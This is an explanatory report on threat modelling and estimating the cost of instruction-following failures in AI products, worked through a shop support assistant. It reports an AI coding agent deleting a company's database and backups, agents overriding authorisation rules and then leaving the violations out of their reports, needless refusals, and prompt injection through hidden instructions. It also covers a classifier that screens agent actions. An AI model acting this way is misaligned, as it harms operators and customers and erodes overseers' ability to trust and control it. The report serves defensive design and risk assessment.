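# Threat modelling and cost-weighting of instruction-following failures in AI products

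## What is an instruction-following failure, and why does its cost depend on the product?

An instruction-following failure is an output or action of an AI product that departs from its operator's or user's instructions. The operator is the company or team that deploys a model in a product. It puts its standing instructions in the system prompt, a text the model receives before the user's messages. The user is whoever then types a request. Failures include a reply in the wrong format, an unauthorised refund, and a refusal of a legitimate request. Product teams try to work out beforehand which failures are possible and how much harm each would do, because minor and ruinous failures can look much alike in a test.

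Suppose a model ignores the instruction "do not change anything else" in three different products. In a word processor, the user asks for a new date in a memo and the model also rewords the second paragraph. If the editor highlights changes, the user sees the stray edit within seconds and clicks undo. *Editing with AI* (2025), a study of doctors revising machine-drafted answers to patients, reports five cases in which the model misapplied an editing instruction, and highlighted changes helped the doctors catch and correct such errors quickly. Without highlights the memo is less harmless than it looks. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, put 19 models through chains of 20 edits to real documents, in pairs of edits that a faultless model would have reversed exactly. Even the best three models corrupted a quarter of the content on average.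 (The experiment tested reversible edits rather than an explicit order to leave the rest alone.)

A customer asks a shop's support assistant to correct a phone number, and the assistant changes the delivery address too. One more command can restore the address, but the customer may not learn of the change until a parcel goes missing. By then the shop is paying for a replacement and for the staff time to sort out the problem. Automatic checks may well not catch the error before then. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) audits 1,368 runs of a simulated retail desk whose scorer mainly checks the final state of the database. In two runs, the agent changed an address without first getting the customer's confirmation and still earned full marks.

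The third product is a coding agent with access to a production database, the live database that a business runs on. In April 2026 such an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental firms, and its backups in a single call to the cloud provider. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* gives the founder's account, which includes a 30-hour outage. An outage is easy to notice, but this deletion was hard to undo. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back*, the provider at first told the company that it could not recover the data, and apparently restored it only days later.

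Severity is how bad a failure's consequences are, regardless of how often it happens. Expected cost is the probability of each type of failure multiplied by the loss it causes, summed over all types and all uses in a period. For a product with N uses a month, where each type of failure has probability p and loss L, the expected monthly cost is N × (p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …). The stray edit to the memo, even if it happens every day for a year, can cause less total loss than one deleted database.

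### Five kinds of failure

Failures also differ in what went wrong, which matters for the remedy.

An omitted requirement is something the system should have done and did not. For example, a coding agent might edit a configuration file and skip the validation check that its rules require after every such change. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on realistic coding work under 25 to 35 rules at a time, and 77.1% of the 8,440 failures it recorded were of this kind. That share probably reflects how people write rules more than how models behave, because the test contained more than three times as many demands as bans and caps, and models broke the two at similar rates (23.8% and 20.8%).

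A broken prohibition is the reverse failure, in which the system does something an instruction forbade, as when an agent leaves generated cache files in a project whose rules ban them. The reworded memo is another example.

A scope violation is an action beyond what the user or operator authorised, even if it serves their goal and the request doesn't forbid it. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on office tasks in which finishing the job means overriding somebody else's authority. For instance, the finance procedure requires two signatures, the payment tool shows that one is missing, and the user who asked for the payment has no power to waive the rule. An agent that pays anyway has done what the user asked but exceeded what the user could authorise. Under pressure to keep going until the task was complete, 12 open models broke such rules in 43.6% of runs when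 the rule was in an internal document, against 8.5% when the user had stated the same rule in the request. Ignorance of the rule explains very little of this, because in 98.3% of the document cases it had already appeared in a tool result before the agent first used a work tool. The average covers a wide range across models, from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b.

Obedience to the wrong party means that the system follows someone who had no right to direct it on that point. For example, a mail assistant asked to summarise a message might forward a file because the message contained an instruction to do so. This is prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in content that a model reads. The same failure happens openly when a user persuades a shop's assistant to exceed the operator's refund limit. In a small pilot with nine older models and four artificial conflicts, Huang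 and colleagues found that system prompts, project files and user instructions tied for precedence, all ahead of tool descriptions. Operators who assume that the system prompt takes precedence may therefore be wrong.

A needless refusal occurs when the system declines a task it should have done, or hands it to a person. For example, a customer confirms a routine address change and the assistant still sends it to the human queue. Such refusals are easy to mistake for good behaviour. Lee and colleagues ran a control version of each task in which no rule applied and the action was permitted. Even there, gpt-oss-20b acted less often than any other model, so some of its clean record on the rules came from not doing the tasks.

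These types of failure can overlap. A deletion that the user had forbidden and had no authority to order is both a broken prohibition and a scope violation. To estimate costs, a team needs narrower failure categories, each a group of failures with similar causes and consequences that the team counts and prices together. An unauthorised refund and an unauthorised address change are both scope violations, but there is no reason to expect them to cost the same.

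### What makes the same failure cheap or dear

Four things about the product do most of the work, and the model is none of them.

The cost of an instruction-following failure depends partly on what the system can access. The PocketOS agent's error began in staging, the copy of a system that developers use for testing, and should have stayed there. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, access tokens with broad permissions let the agent reach production.

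The cost also depends on whether anyone can undo the effect. The backups sat on the same volume as the live data, and the provider's interface let a single call wipe both without asking for confirmation. A confirmation step would have been a guardrail, meaning a safeguard around the model that limits what it can reach, checks its inputs or outputs, or stops an action. Guardrails can also fail, either by letting a harmful action through (a miss) or by stopping a legitimate one (a wrong block). The founder blamed these surroundings more than the model. He has an interest in saying so, since much of that blame falls on his supplier, but his account is sound because the same mistaken command would have done far less damage with a narrower token or with backups stored elsewhere. Even a full restoration only partly undoes the harm, since the 30 hours are still lost.

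The loss also depends on who notices the failure and when. The memo's author may notice at once, the shop's customer perhaps a week later. Lee and colleagues found that agents often did not disclose the violation in their final reports. An unnoticed error can also be repeated, so late discovery increases the number of losses as well as the size of each.

Finally, the cost depends on who bears the loss. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident entry with a machine-written summary, lists the platform's customers among those harmed. The operator bears only part of their losses, through refunds, complaints and cancelled contracts. An operator that counts only its own share will therefore set the cost too low. This probably happens most with needless refusals, since the person turned away often just leaves.

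*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a conceptual framework for costing deployed language models, makes the same point by comparing similar technology in different settings. Moderate failure is tolerable in a research assistant because users can often check the answer and ask again. Almost no failure is tolerable in a support system that takes irreversible actions, and the paper recommends that such a system verify before it executes anything.

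### What a pass rate leaves out

Teams usually see instruction following reported as the share of test cases a model passes, which leaves out how much each failure costs. In a hypothetical product that handles 100,000 requests a month, Model A follows instructions 95% of the time, and its 5,000 failures are all formatting slips that cost ten cents each to fix, or $500 in total. Model B follows instructions 99% of the time. Of its 1,000 failures, 990 are the same formatting slips ($99) and ten are refunds to the wrong account at $300 each ($3,000). Model B's failures cost $3,099, about six times as much as Model A's, despite its higher pass rate.

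Real models do seem to differ in this way, at least in their factual errors. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) graded answers from 21 open-weight models on a severity scale from 0 to 4. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both erred on 58.6% of the questions, but DeepSeek's error count fell much more slowly as severity increased. The paper is a single-author preprint about facts rather than instructions, and its ranking of models did not hold on a coarser severity scale, so it supports the general idea better than any particular comparison.

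The standard way to count instruction-following failures comes from IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. It has 541 prompts built from 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, such as a word limit, a ban on commas or output in JSON (a data format that other software reads). Its four scores are the share of prompts with every instruction followed and the share of single instructions followed, each under a strict reading and a loose one that allows things like stray bold marks. All four count every violation alike, so a forbidden comma in a poem counts the same as a malformed JSON file that halts a payment run. That is a reasonable choice for comparing models objectively, which was IFEval's purpose.

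Frontier models now score near the maximum on IFEval, but its successors are harder and closer to real use. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains over 1,600 expert-written prompts with up to 20 criteria each, including long conversations under a system prompt. GPT-5 met every criterion on 86.9% of the complicated single requests but on only 72.8% of the system-prompt cases. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spreads constraints over four to ten turns, and the best of the 14 models tested satisfied all of them in 48.4% of the program-checked tasks. Harness-IF and Unfinished-Bench examine what agents did, which matters because the output doesn't always show whether an instruction was followed. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) gives the example of an agent told to read each file individually, where the final text looks the same whether or not the agent did so.

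Scoring has changed much less than the tasks. ComplexIF multiplies a task's constraint scores, each 0 or 1, so missing any one constraint reduces the task's score to zero. *EIFBENCH* (2025) averages scores of 0 and 1. *The Instruction Gap* (2026) compares 13 models on company document tasks by raw number of violations. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) reports a "graded severity", but this is the share of constraints broken. Unfinished-Bench gives results for seven categories of risk, but its overall rate counts a payment released during a fraud review the same as a message to someone who had opted out.

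Some benchmarks use weights, but mostly not to reflect the damage a failure would cause. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) gives 10% of the score to following an outline and 90% to everything else, which keeps a model in training from earning marks for form alone. *CFBench* (2024) puts a user's primary requirements ahead of secondary ones. In *InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents that run computing infrastructure, the weight of a check is one minus the share of attempts that passed it, plus 0.1. A check that every model passes therefore carries the least weight, even if failing it would destroy the customer's data. *RedacBench* (2026) and *ContractBench* (2026) come closest to weighting by consequence. *RedacBench* rates confidentiality policies from 1 to 5 by practical impact, and *ContractBench* attaches severity scores to types of agent failure. *NAQD Env* (2026) reports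 violations separately, does not rank models by an overall weighted score, and describes its weights as design choices rather than estimates of real-world value.

A general benchmark probably cannot do much better at reflecting the loss from a broken instruction. That loss depends on the product's permissions, backups, reviewers and contracts, and the people who write the test do not know which products will use the model.

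### The decisions a team faces

So the team has to set the weights itself. It starts with a threat model, a structured account of what can go wrong, through whom or what it can happen, and what effect it would have, covering accidents as well as attacks. The team then estimates how often each category of failure occurs and how much loss one occurrence causes. It uses those estimates to set thresholds, such as how sure the system must be before it acts alone and when it should ask or decline. Some failures will get past any threshold, so the team also uses the estimates to judge which guardrails would prevent more loss than they add through price, delay and mistaken blocks.

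Written policy comes last. It states who may approve what, who watches which figures, and which categories get a failure budget, which is a limit on frequency that the team sets in advance and does not trade against benefits. Abbas and colleagues set such limits for harms like a severe clinical error. They leave these harms out of the cost sum because adding a severity score to an amount of money gives a total with no meaningful unit.

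## How does a team find out which failures its product can have?

Threat modelling examines a product's design and can begin before anyone has used the product, while error analysis examines records of what the product did. The two methods reveal rather different failures, and a team whose product handles money or private data probably needs both.

As an invented example, an online shop has a support assistant that answers questions about its policies, reads customer records and can issue refunds. To build a threat model for the assistant, the team describes the system, notes what it can access and with whose authority, lists what could make it go wrong, traces each cause to a consequence, and records existing safeguards.

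### What the product can reach

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends first identifying what needs protection, then describing the system as it really runs, because design documents simplify it. The shop has to protect its money, its customers' data and the accuracy of what it tells them. According to Microsoft, teams often under-protect abstract assets like accuracy, although failures in them do the most lasting damage.

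For the description itself, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, offer a compact notation. They write a deployment as

S = (M, C, D, T, A, H)

where M is the model, C the pipeline that assembles its prompt and context, D the data sources it can access, T its tools and other outside connections, A the authority people have delegated to it, and H the human oversight, including the arrangements for responding to incidents. Two products can share M and differ in everything else. Suppose the shop also runs a simple policy bot on the same model:

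| Element | Policy bot | Support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Model X | Model X |
| Context | System prompt, policy pages, the customer's messages | The same, plus customer records and order notes |
| Data | Public policy pages | Policy pages and every customer's record |
| Tools | None | Record lookup, refunds, handover to staff |
| Authority | To reply | To reply, and to refund up to $100 without approval |
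| Oversight | Staff read a sample of chats | Staff read a sample of chats and approve larger refunds |

The policy bot cannot pay anyone or reveal a record it has no access to, however badly the model behaves, so its threat model is mostly about wrong or offensive answers. The support assistant can give the same wrong answers, and it can also lose money and leak data. Customers write the order notes, so an instruction hidden in one would reach a model that can act on it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang consider risks most urgent where a system combines untrusted content, private data and external actions. They give a public chatbot without tools medium priority, and an agent with access to email, a calendar and a browser high priority. Those ratings are their own judgement and are not based on incident counts, but the comparison in the table agrees with them.

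Teams can easily forget to ask whose authority the system uses. The shop may have connected the record lookup through a single account that can open every customer's file, so that only the model's reading of the conversation keeps one customer from seeing another's data. If the lookup runs with the logged-in customer's permissions instead, the model can still misread the conversation, but it can't open another customer's file. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that has legitimate authority and lets someone else direct its actions. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call this the most dangerous pattern in agents, and want systems to track who authorised each action and which untrusted content influenced it.

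### What could make it go wrong

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why a coding agent might take a dangerous action:

- Overeager behaviour: the agent understands the user's goal and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve. It might use a credential it happened to find.
- An honest mistake: the agent misjudges how far an action's effects reach, for example by taking a shared resource for a test copy.
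- Prompt injection: for a coding agent, the hidden text may sit in a file, a web page or a tool's output.
- A misaligned model: the agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for it.

Auto mode lets the agent work without asking the user to approve each step. Instead, a second model, called a classifier, reviews the riskier actions before they run and allows or blocks each one. Anthropic tuned the classifier to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because it had specific examples of both from internal testing. A separate check scans what the agent reads for injected instructions. The classifier is meant to block a dangerous action whatever caused it, so the team can stop the action without correctly diagnosing the cause. The team does need examples to tune the classifier, which is a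 good reason to keep an incident log from the start, as Anthropic does.

The list carries over to the shop fairly well. An overeager assistant might refund a delivery fee when the customer had only complained about the courier. An assistant that confuses two customers with the same surname has made an honest mistake. But a coding agent usually works for the person typing, while the shop's assistant works for the shop and talks to strangers. The shop should therefore add open persuasion by the user as a separate cause.

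Anthropic's list also covers only dangerous actions, so it leaves out needless refusals. It doesn't cover faults outside the model either, such as an out-of-date policy page. Ready-made lists can fill some of the gaps. Microsoft publishes a taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents for engineers to use alongside threat modelling during design.

### From cause to consequence

An attack tree is a diagram with a loss, or an attacker's goal, at the top and the ways of reaching it branching out below. At an OR branch any one step is enough, while at an AND branch all of them have to happen. The support assistant discloses another customer's data only if it opens the wrong record AND nothing checks that the record belongs to the logged-in customer. It might open the wrong record because it confused two people, OR because a customer claimed to be somebody else, OR because hidden text steered it. Adding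 the missing check in ordinary code would prevent the disclosure in all three cases.

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, built trees like this for a representative healthcare assistant, which answers clinical questions, draws on patient records and calls outside tools. They had already listed threats component by component, but found them too vague to rank, because they couldn't tell from a threat to one component what would happen to the patient. So they started again from three possible attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking patient records, and cutting off access to the system.

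They then scored the risks under the goal of interfering with medical procedures. Likelihood runs from 1 (rare, needing insider access or unusual conditions) to 5 (trivial, or already seen in the field), depending on how much domain knowledge and technical skill the easiest path requires. Impact runs from 1 (no clinical harm) to 5 (life-threatening harm or system-wide failure), and the risk score is the product of the two. Misdiagnosis of a critical illness scored highest, at 20 (4 × 5), followed by corrupted medication recommendations at 16 (4 × 4), unauthorised procedures at 12 (3 × 4) and mixed-up patient data at 9 (3 × 3).

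The ranking is fragile because a single point of impact separates misdiagnosis from corrupted medication. Both have the same likelihood, since prompt injection is the easiest path to each. One of the paper's examples of a corrupted recommendation is an unsafe dose of a cardiac drug, which could well be life-threatening. That would raise the impact to 5 and make the two scores equal. The paper also leaves checking its authors' scores with clinicians and security practitioners to future work. A likelihood of 4 measures how easy an attack is, so it can't stand in for the number of failures per month needed to calculate an expected cost.

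The trees are more useful than the scores, I would say, for finding where a safeguard would do most good.

 

A follow-up, *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026), found that conventional hacking, attacks on the model and manipulated prompts often converge on a few dominant paths and shared choke points. This finding comes from analysing a model of a system, and nobody has yet tested it on a live one. The follow-up also shows where to add existing safeguards to the tree. Some, such as a login for the shop, make it harder to get into a position to cause the failure. Others, such as a refund limit enforced by ordinary code, make the failing step itself harder. A third group, such as a daily cap on total refunds, limits the damage afterwards.

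A safeguard on the list may not work, however. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studies a personal-assistant system that Wu designed and runs, and reports that 67 automated checks had silently been executing empty strings for months. The system's operators now break things on purpose to see whether each check fires. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also suggest questions for the people in the loop, including whether the person who approves an action sees an accurate preview of it, and whether the team could reconstruct the tool calls and approvals after an incident.

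### Accidents without an attacker

The healthcare trees start from what an attacker wants, as is usual in security. Hazard analysis, which comes from safety engineering, starts from the accident. Engineers use one version, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in aviation and for autonomous vehicles. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) sets out its four steps for AI systems. First, the team names the losses it wants to avoid and the hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to those losses. Second, it draws the control structure, which shows who or what directs each process, through which actions, and with what feedback. Third, it looks for control actions that would be unsafe. Fourth, it works out the scenarios in which those actions would occur.

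A team can turn each hazard into a rule that forbids it. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) turns the hazard that an agent transmits sensitive data to outsiders into the constraint that it must not do so. For the shop, the hazard "the assistant pays a refund to someone who is not owed one" becomes the rule that the assistant must not pay such a refund.

STPA is useful here because a loss can occur while every component works properly. Suppose the shop extends its return period from 30 to 60 days for the holidays and updates its website, but not the copy of the policy that the assistant reads. The search finds the right page, the model quotes it accurately, and the assistant turns away customers who are entitled to a refund. The fault is that nothing updates the copy when the website changes, so looking for attackers or broken parts would not reveal it. *Towards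 Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes STPA for agents with tools because hazards in software often come from interactions between parts.

A team using hazard analysis may treat an unlikely combination of events as negligible because it is thinking about accidents. An attacker will cause that combination deliberately, and repeat it if doing so is useful. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, argue that safety and security should be analysed together in agents, because security failures often harm users and harmless-looking requests can too. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to plan the day efficiently and it cancels a doctor's appointment. Hazard analysis and threat modelling already overlap in practice. Microsoft includes accidental misuse in its threat modelling, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis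 for Frontier AI using STPA* takes its hazards from a threat model.

### Reading the logs

Once people are using the product, the team can see how it fails by reading traces. A trace is a record of one interaction, including the messages and any tool calls. *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) describes a procedure adapted from qualitative social research. A person who knows the subject reads traces and writes a free-form note on anything that went wrong, then groups similar notes into categories and counts the failures in each.

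Expertise matters because an engineer who has never handled a return may not notice when the product misstates the return policy. Husain and Shankar advise annotating at least 30 traces by hand before looking at suggestions from an AI agent. The agent can then search the remaining traces for likely instances of the failures already described, and the person accepts or rejects what it finds. The person stops when more traces neither reveal new kinds of failure nor change the existing ones. Husain and Shankar suggest a pool of roughly 100 varied traces as a rule of thumb.

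*A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (Husain, 2025) describes Nurture Boss, a company with an AI assistant for the apartment-rental business. Over 60% of all problems were awkward conversation flow, failure to hand over to a person, or trouble with rescheduling. The assistant failed 66% of the time on requests such as booking a tour "two weeks from now". After the team wrote tests for date handling and worked on the problem, the success rate rose from 33% to 95%.

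The categories depend on who reads the traces. Reviewers also tend to change their standards as they go, so it makes sense to relabel the early traces once the categories have settled. Husain quotes a product developer who realised while grading outputs that he had been judging certain edge cases inconsistently. Researchers use more readers, and *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025), which sorts the failures of coding tools in a similar way, used two annotators for a pilot and four for the full set. A small product team can rarely spare that many people, but having a second person label a few dozen traces would at least show which categories are ambiguous.

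### What each method misses

Threat modelling tends to miss dull, local failures. Few designers of a rental assistant would have listed the phrase "two weeks from now" as a threat. In *Automating Error Analysis*, Husain (2026) says that writing a grading rubric before looking at any data is a common mistake. He bases this on his consulting experience, and he sells a course on the method. He mainly criticises generic measures such as "toxicity" or "hallucination", so his criticism applies less to a threat model that a team has built around its own tools and data.

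Wu provides something closer to a measurement, an audit of 15 incidents in a single system with one human operator. The system's declared rules had prevented none of the incidents, but rules added afterwards could block a repeat in 87% of cases. The figure of zero results from how the incidents were selected. Wu included only those that reached production and went unnoticed by automated checks for a time, which excludes any failure the rules had prevented. The audit is more informative about how people discovered the failures. Roughly 70% came to light because a person read the system's output, after going unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In one case, an error page had ended up in stored data, and the model turned it into a confident report about a crisis at a software platform. No independent annotators checked the classification of the incidents.

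Logs have the opposite weakness, since they contain only what has already happened, and a sample contains only some of that. Suppose the support assistant discloses another customer's data in one conversation in 10,000. A random sample of 100 traces has about a 99% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰) of containing no such case, and someone would have to read about 30,000 traces for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At 100,000 conversations a month, the disclosure would happen about ten times a month. Choosing varied traces instead of random ones may help, as may searching for failures already listed in the threat model, but neither is much use for finding an attack that nobody has tried yet.

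Some failures leave little trace in the log even when they are common. A needless refusal, for instance, can look like a short, polite conversation. Similarly, Wu notes that the study's data do not include failures that were still silent when it ended.

### Five categories for the support assistant

The shop's team now has a long list of causes from the threat model and many notes from the logs. (Before launch, the team can read the assistant's answers to realistic customer questions written by a model, as Husain recommends for products without users.) The team merges related entries and separates those whose losses differ greatly, which gives five failure categories.

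| Failure category | Typical causes | Consequence | Safeguard to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken format | The model omits a case code that the shop's software reads | The case stalls until someone repairs it | Automatic format check |
| Wrong policy stated | Outdated page, misread exception | The customer acts on false information | Staff reading a sample of chats |
| Unauthorised refund | Overeager help, persuasion, hidden instructions, mistaken identity | Money goes to someone not entitled to it | $100 limit, staff approval above it |
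| Another customer's data disclosed | Mistaken identity, false claim of identity, hidden instructions | A third party loses privacy | Comparison of record and login, if it exists |
| Needless refusal | Overcautious model, vague rule, failed lookup | A customer goes without help, or staff do the work | Handover to staff |

A team reading its logs would probably find broken formats and needless handovers within the first hundred traces. Disclosure of another customer's data may never appear in a sample, and is on the list because the team identified it through threat modelling. Wrong policy statements could be found either way, but a person reading the logs would have to know the policy to spot them.

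Unauthorised refunds have the most varied causes, but they form one category because they all go through the same tool and are subject to the same limit. The category includes a $40 refund to a customer who isn't entitled to it. The amount is within the assistant's limit, but that doesn't mean the shop owes the refund.

Some incidents fit two categories. The assistant might wrongly tell a customer that worn shoes are returnable, and then pay the refund. Husain and Shankar suggest concentrating on the first failure in a trace, because early errors cause later ones. By that rule, which works well for repairs, the team would file this case under wrong policy. For costing, the team does better to file it under unauthorised refund, where the money was lost, and note the misread policy as the cause, because otherwise it may count the same $40 twice.

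The list needs updating when the product changes. If the shop later lets the assistant change delivery addresses, the assistant gains both a new tool and more authority, and the team needs to add a category for parcels sent to the wrong address.

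## How is the cost of each kind of failure estimated?

The shop now has five failure categories and wants to know which of them costs it most. It can apply the expected-cost formula from the start of the report to each one:

C = N × p × L

N is the number of conversations in a month, p is the share in which the failure happens, and L is the average loss. Teams estimate p and L from samples, tests and incident records, which vary widely in quality. Before measuring anything, a team has to decide which losses to include in L.

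### Early detection

Since a late discovery usually costs more, L is an average over early and late ones. If the shop catches a share d of the failures early, then

L = d × L(early) + (1 − d) × L(late)

Suppose staff who notice a wrong policy statement the same day can correct it with a message that takes $5 of working time, while a statement the customer has already acted on costs $75 in goodwill payments, postage and complaints. If staff catch half of the statements in time, the average loss is $40 per statement. If they catch 80%, it falls to $19, even though the assistant makes just as many mistakes.

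If one outdated page leads to ten wrong statements a day at $40 each, the total cost is $800 if the shop corrects the page after two days and $12,000 if it takes thirty.

A team may catch costly failures less often than minor ones. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 experienced users of AI agents, and the failures that participants rated more severe were also the ones they considered harder to notice. These ratings are impressions, and people who had never encountered a failure thought it harder to notice than people who had, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the pattern. Still, if the shop measured d on missing case codes, which its software catches at once, and used the same figure for data disclosures, it would probably greatly underestimate the cost of the disclosures.

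### The support assistant's monthly cost

The table prices the five categories at 100,000 conversations a month. Every rate and loss in it is invented.

| Failure category | Share of conversations | Failures a month | Loss per failure | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless refusal | 4% | 4,000 | $6 | $24,000 |
| Another customer's data disclosed | 0.001% | 1 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Wrong policy stated | 0.3% | 300 | $40 | $12,000 |
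| Unauthorised refund | 0.02% | 20 | $150 | $3,000 |
| Broken format | 2% | 2,000 | $0.50 | $1,000 |
| Total | | 6,321 | | $60,000 |

An unauthorised refund costs $150 on average. This is more than the $100 the assistant can pay without approval because it includes the staff time spent tracing the payment and a few larger refunds that staff approved based on the assistant's incorrect case summaries. The disclosure rate is a tenth of the rate in the earlier sampling example.

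Broken formats are the second most common category, at almost a third of all failures, but they rank last by cost, at less than 2% of the total. Disclosures are the least common but rank second by cost, with a single disclosure accounting for a third of the total. Needless refusals rank first by both count and cost. They would rank fourth by severity alone, because each one costs just $6.

The $20,000 for disclosures is an average over many months. If disclosures happen independently at a rate of one a month, about 37% of months will have none and about 26% will have two or more. A manager who checks only last month's records may find no cost from disclosures. Expected cost also doesn't reflect how losses are spread out. Losing $20,000 every month has the same expected cost as a one-in-50 chance each month of losing $1 million, but a small shop might not survive the $1 million loss. It would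 have good reason to spend more on preventing such a loss than the formula alone would justify.

### How much depends on one guess

The loss per disclosure is the least certain number in the table. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, show one way to arrive at such a figure. They call it the price of error, meaning the amount that an organisation would pay to avoid a single error. Their worked example is medical diagnosis, where they multiply the cost of a malpractice lawsuit, about $500,000, by the chance that an error leads to one. To get that chance they use Bayes' theorem, which converts the share of lawsuits that follow a real error into the share of errors that lead to a lawsuit:

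P(lawsuit | error) = P(error | lawsuit) × P(lawsuit) ÷ P(error) = (2/3 × 1/100,000) ÷ 1/100 ≈ 1/1,500

This estimate assumes that two thirds of lawsuits follow a genuine error, that a doctor is sued about once in 100,000 diagnoses, and that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. The result is $333 per error. The same passage gives the price as "about $1,000", three times as much, and the inputs don't support much more precision than that. For example, the error rate of one in 100 is a rough adjustment of a finding that one adult in 20 experiences a diagnostic error each year, and halving the one-in-100 rate would double the price per error.

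The shop can build up its own figure in the same way. Suppose that investigating a disclosure and informing the affected customer costs $2,000, and that one disclosure in 25 leads to a claim or fine of $450,000. Then

L = $2,000 + 0.04 × $450,000 = $20,000

The shop has probably never faced such a claim, so the 4% is a guess. If no disclosure ever led to one, the loss would be $2,000. If nearly all of them did, it would be close to half a million. The sensible thing is to try the whole range and see what changes:

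| Loss per disclosure | Monthly cost of disclosures | Rank by cost | Share of total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $2,000 | Fourth | 5% |
| $20,000 | $20,000 | Second | 33% |
| $500,000 | $500,000 | First | 93% |

Disclosures cost more than needless refusals once the loss from a disclosure passes $24,000. Raising the chance of a claim from 4% to 5% brings that loss to $24,500, so the shop can't really say which of the two costs more. But needless refusals rank first or second at every value, and the order of the other four categories doesn't change. The shop can therefore start work on needless refusals without settling what a disclosure costs.

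Zellinger and Thomson also recommend testing a range of prices, and they report that the best choice of model is often the same across most of it. They compared six models on hard mathematics questions, some of them reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If delay cost nothing, the reasoning models were the better buy as soon as an error cost more than one cent. If delay cost $10 a minute, the threshold rose to $10. A team that puts its cost per error somewhere between $50 and $5,000 would get the same answer anywhere in that range. (The models date from 2025, so the thresholds themselves have probably moved.)

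### Whose losses count

The malpractice calculation counts only the cost of lawsuits. By its figures, about one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit, so it assigns no cost to the other 1,499, however badly they turned out for the patients. This is a reasonable estimate of legal exposure, but a hospital that used it as the full cost of a wrong diagnosis would spend far too little on preventing wrong diagnoses.

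The shop's accounts can even show a failure as a gain. Suppose the assistant wrongly tells a customer that she can't return a coat, and she gives up an $80 refund that the shop owes her. If L covers only the shop's own losses, this failure has a negative cost because the shop keeps the $80, and the shop has a financial reason not to fix the outdated policy page.

In their framework for costing deployed models, Abbas and colleagues define L as the damage to everyone a failure affects, including the time a customer spends putting it right and anything she loses by acting on a wrong answer. They define it this broadly because counting only refunds, fines and legal exposure omits what users and third parties lose. A product can then look efficient because the people it harms are cheap to compensate or have no legal claim.

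They add that a payment which only moves money from one party to another should count at its net damage, not its face value. Of the $150 for an unauthorised refund, perhaps $90 is the refund itself, which somebody else now has, and $60 is staff time. On this rule the category costs $1,200 a month instead of $3,000. The rule makes sense for judging harm to society, but a shop deciding how carefully to guard its refunds will reasonably want to count the $90 too. Taken literally, the rule would also cancel out the customer's lost $80, because the shop gained what she lost. That conflicts with counting what users lose by acting on wrong answers, and they don't say which principle should take priority. The simplest solution is to list the operator's losses and everybody else's in separate columns, so that nothing cancels out and readers can see who bears each loss.

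The operator has an interest in estimating low losses and setting generous budgets, because both make its product look more acceptable. Abbas and colleagues want regulators, independent third parties or the affected communities to help set these figures, depending on the field. At the very least, the operator should publish its figures with the reasons for them.

### Harms without a defensible price

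The risk-adjusted deployment efficiency (RADE) framework divides failure categories into those that have a defensible price, such as a refund paid in error, and those that a team can only rank by severity, such as the disclosure of sensitive personal data. A harm is unpriced by default if it falls on people who never accepted the risk or if its price would be based only on assumption.

Only priced failures enter the expected cost of a request:

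C = C(inference) + C(retries) + C(review) + Σ pₖLₖ

The first three terms are the costs of running the model, of trying again after a weak answer, and of having people check the result. The sum runs over every priced category k. The quantity to maximise is the net value

RADE = U − λC

where U is the expected value of the requests that the system completes correctly, and λ converts money into the unit of U (if U is already in money, λ is 1). A system is eligible only if it satisfies

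pₖ ≤ εₖ

for every critical category, where εₖ is the failure budget. The critical categories are all the unpriced ones, plus any priced ones that the team also wants to cap. Delay, computing resources and the exposure of private data have limits of their own.

A team that adopts these equations can't simply copy its existing loss figures into them. The shop's $6 for a needless refusal covers the time of the staff member who takes over and the sales lost when customers give up. In RADE, the staff time counts as review and U already excludes the lost sales, so adding the $6 as well would count the same loss twice.

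The paper subtracts cost from value because dividing value by cost rewards systems that do very little very cheaply. Suppose each correct answer is worth $1. One system answers 20% of requests correctly and costs $0.01 per request, and another answers 90% correctly and costs $0.10 per request. The ratio of value to cost is 20 for the first and 9 for the second. The net value per request is $0.19 for the first and $0.80 for the second, so an operator would choose the second.

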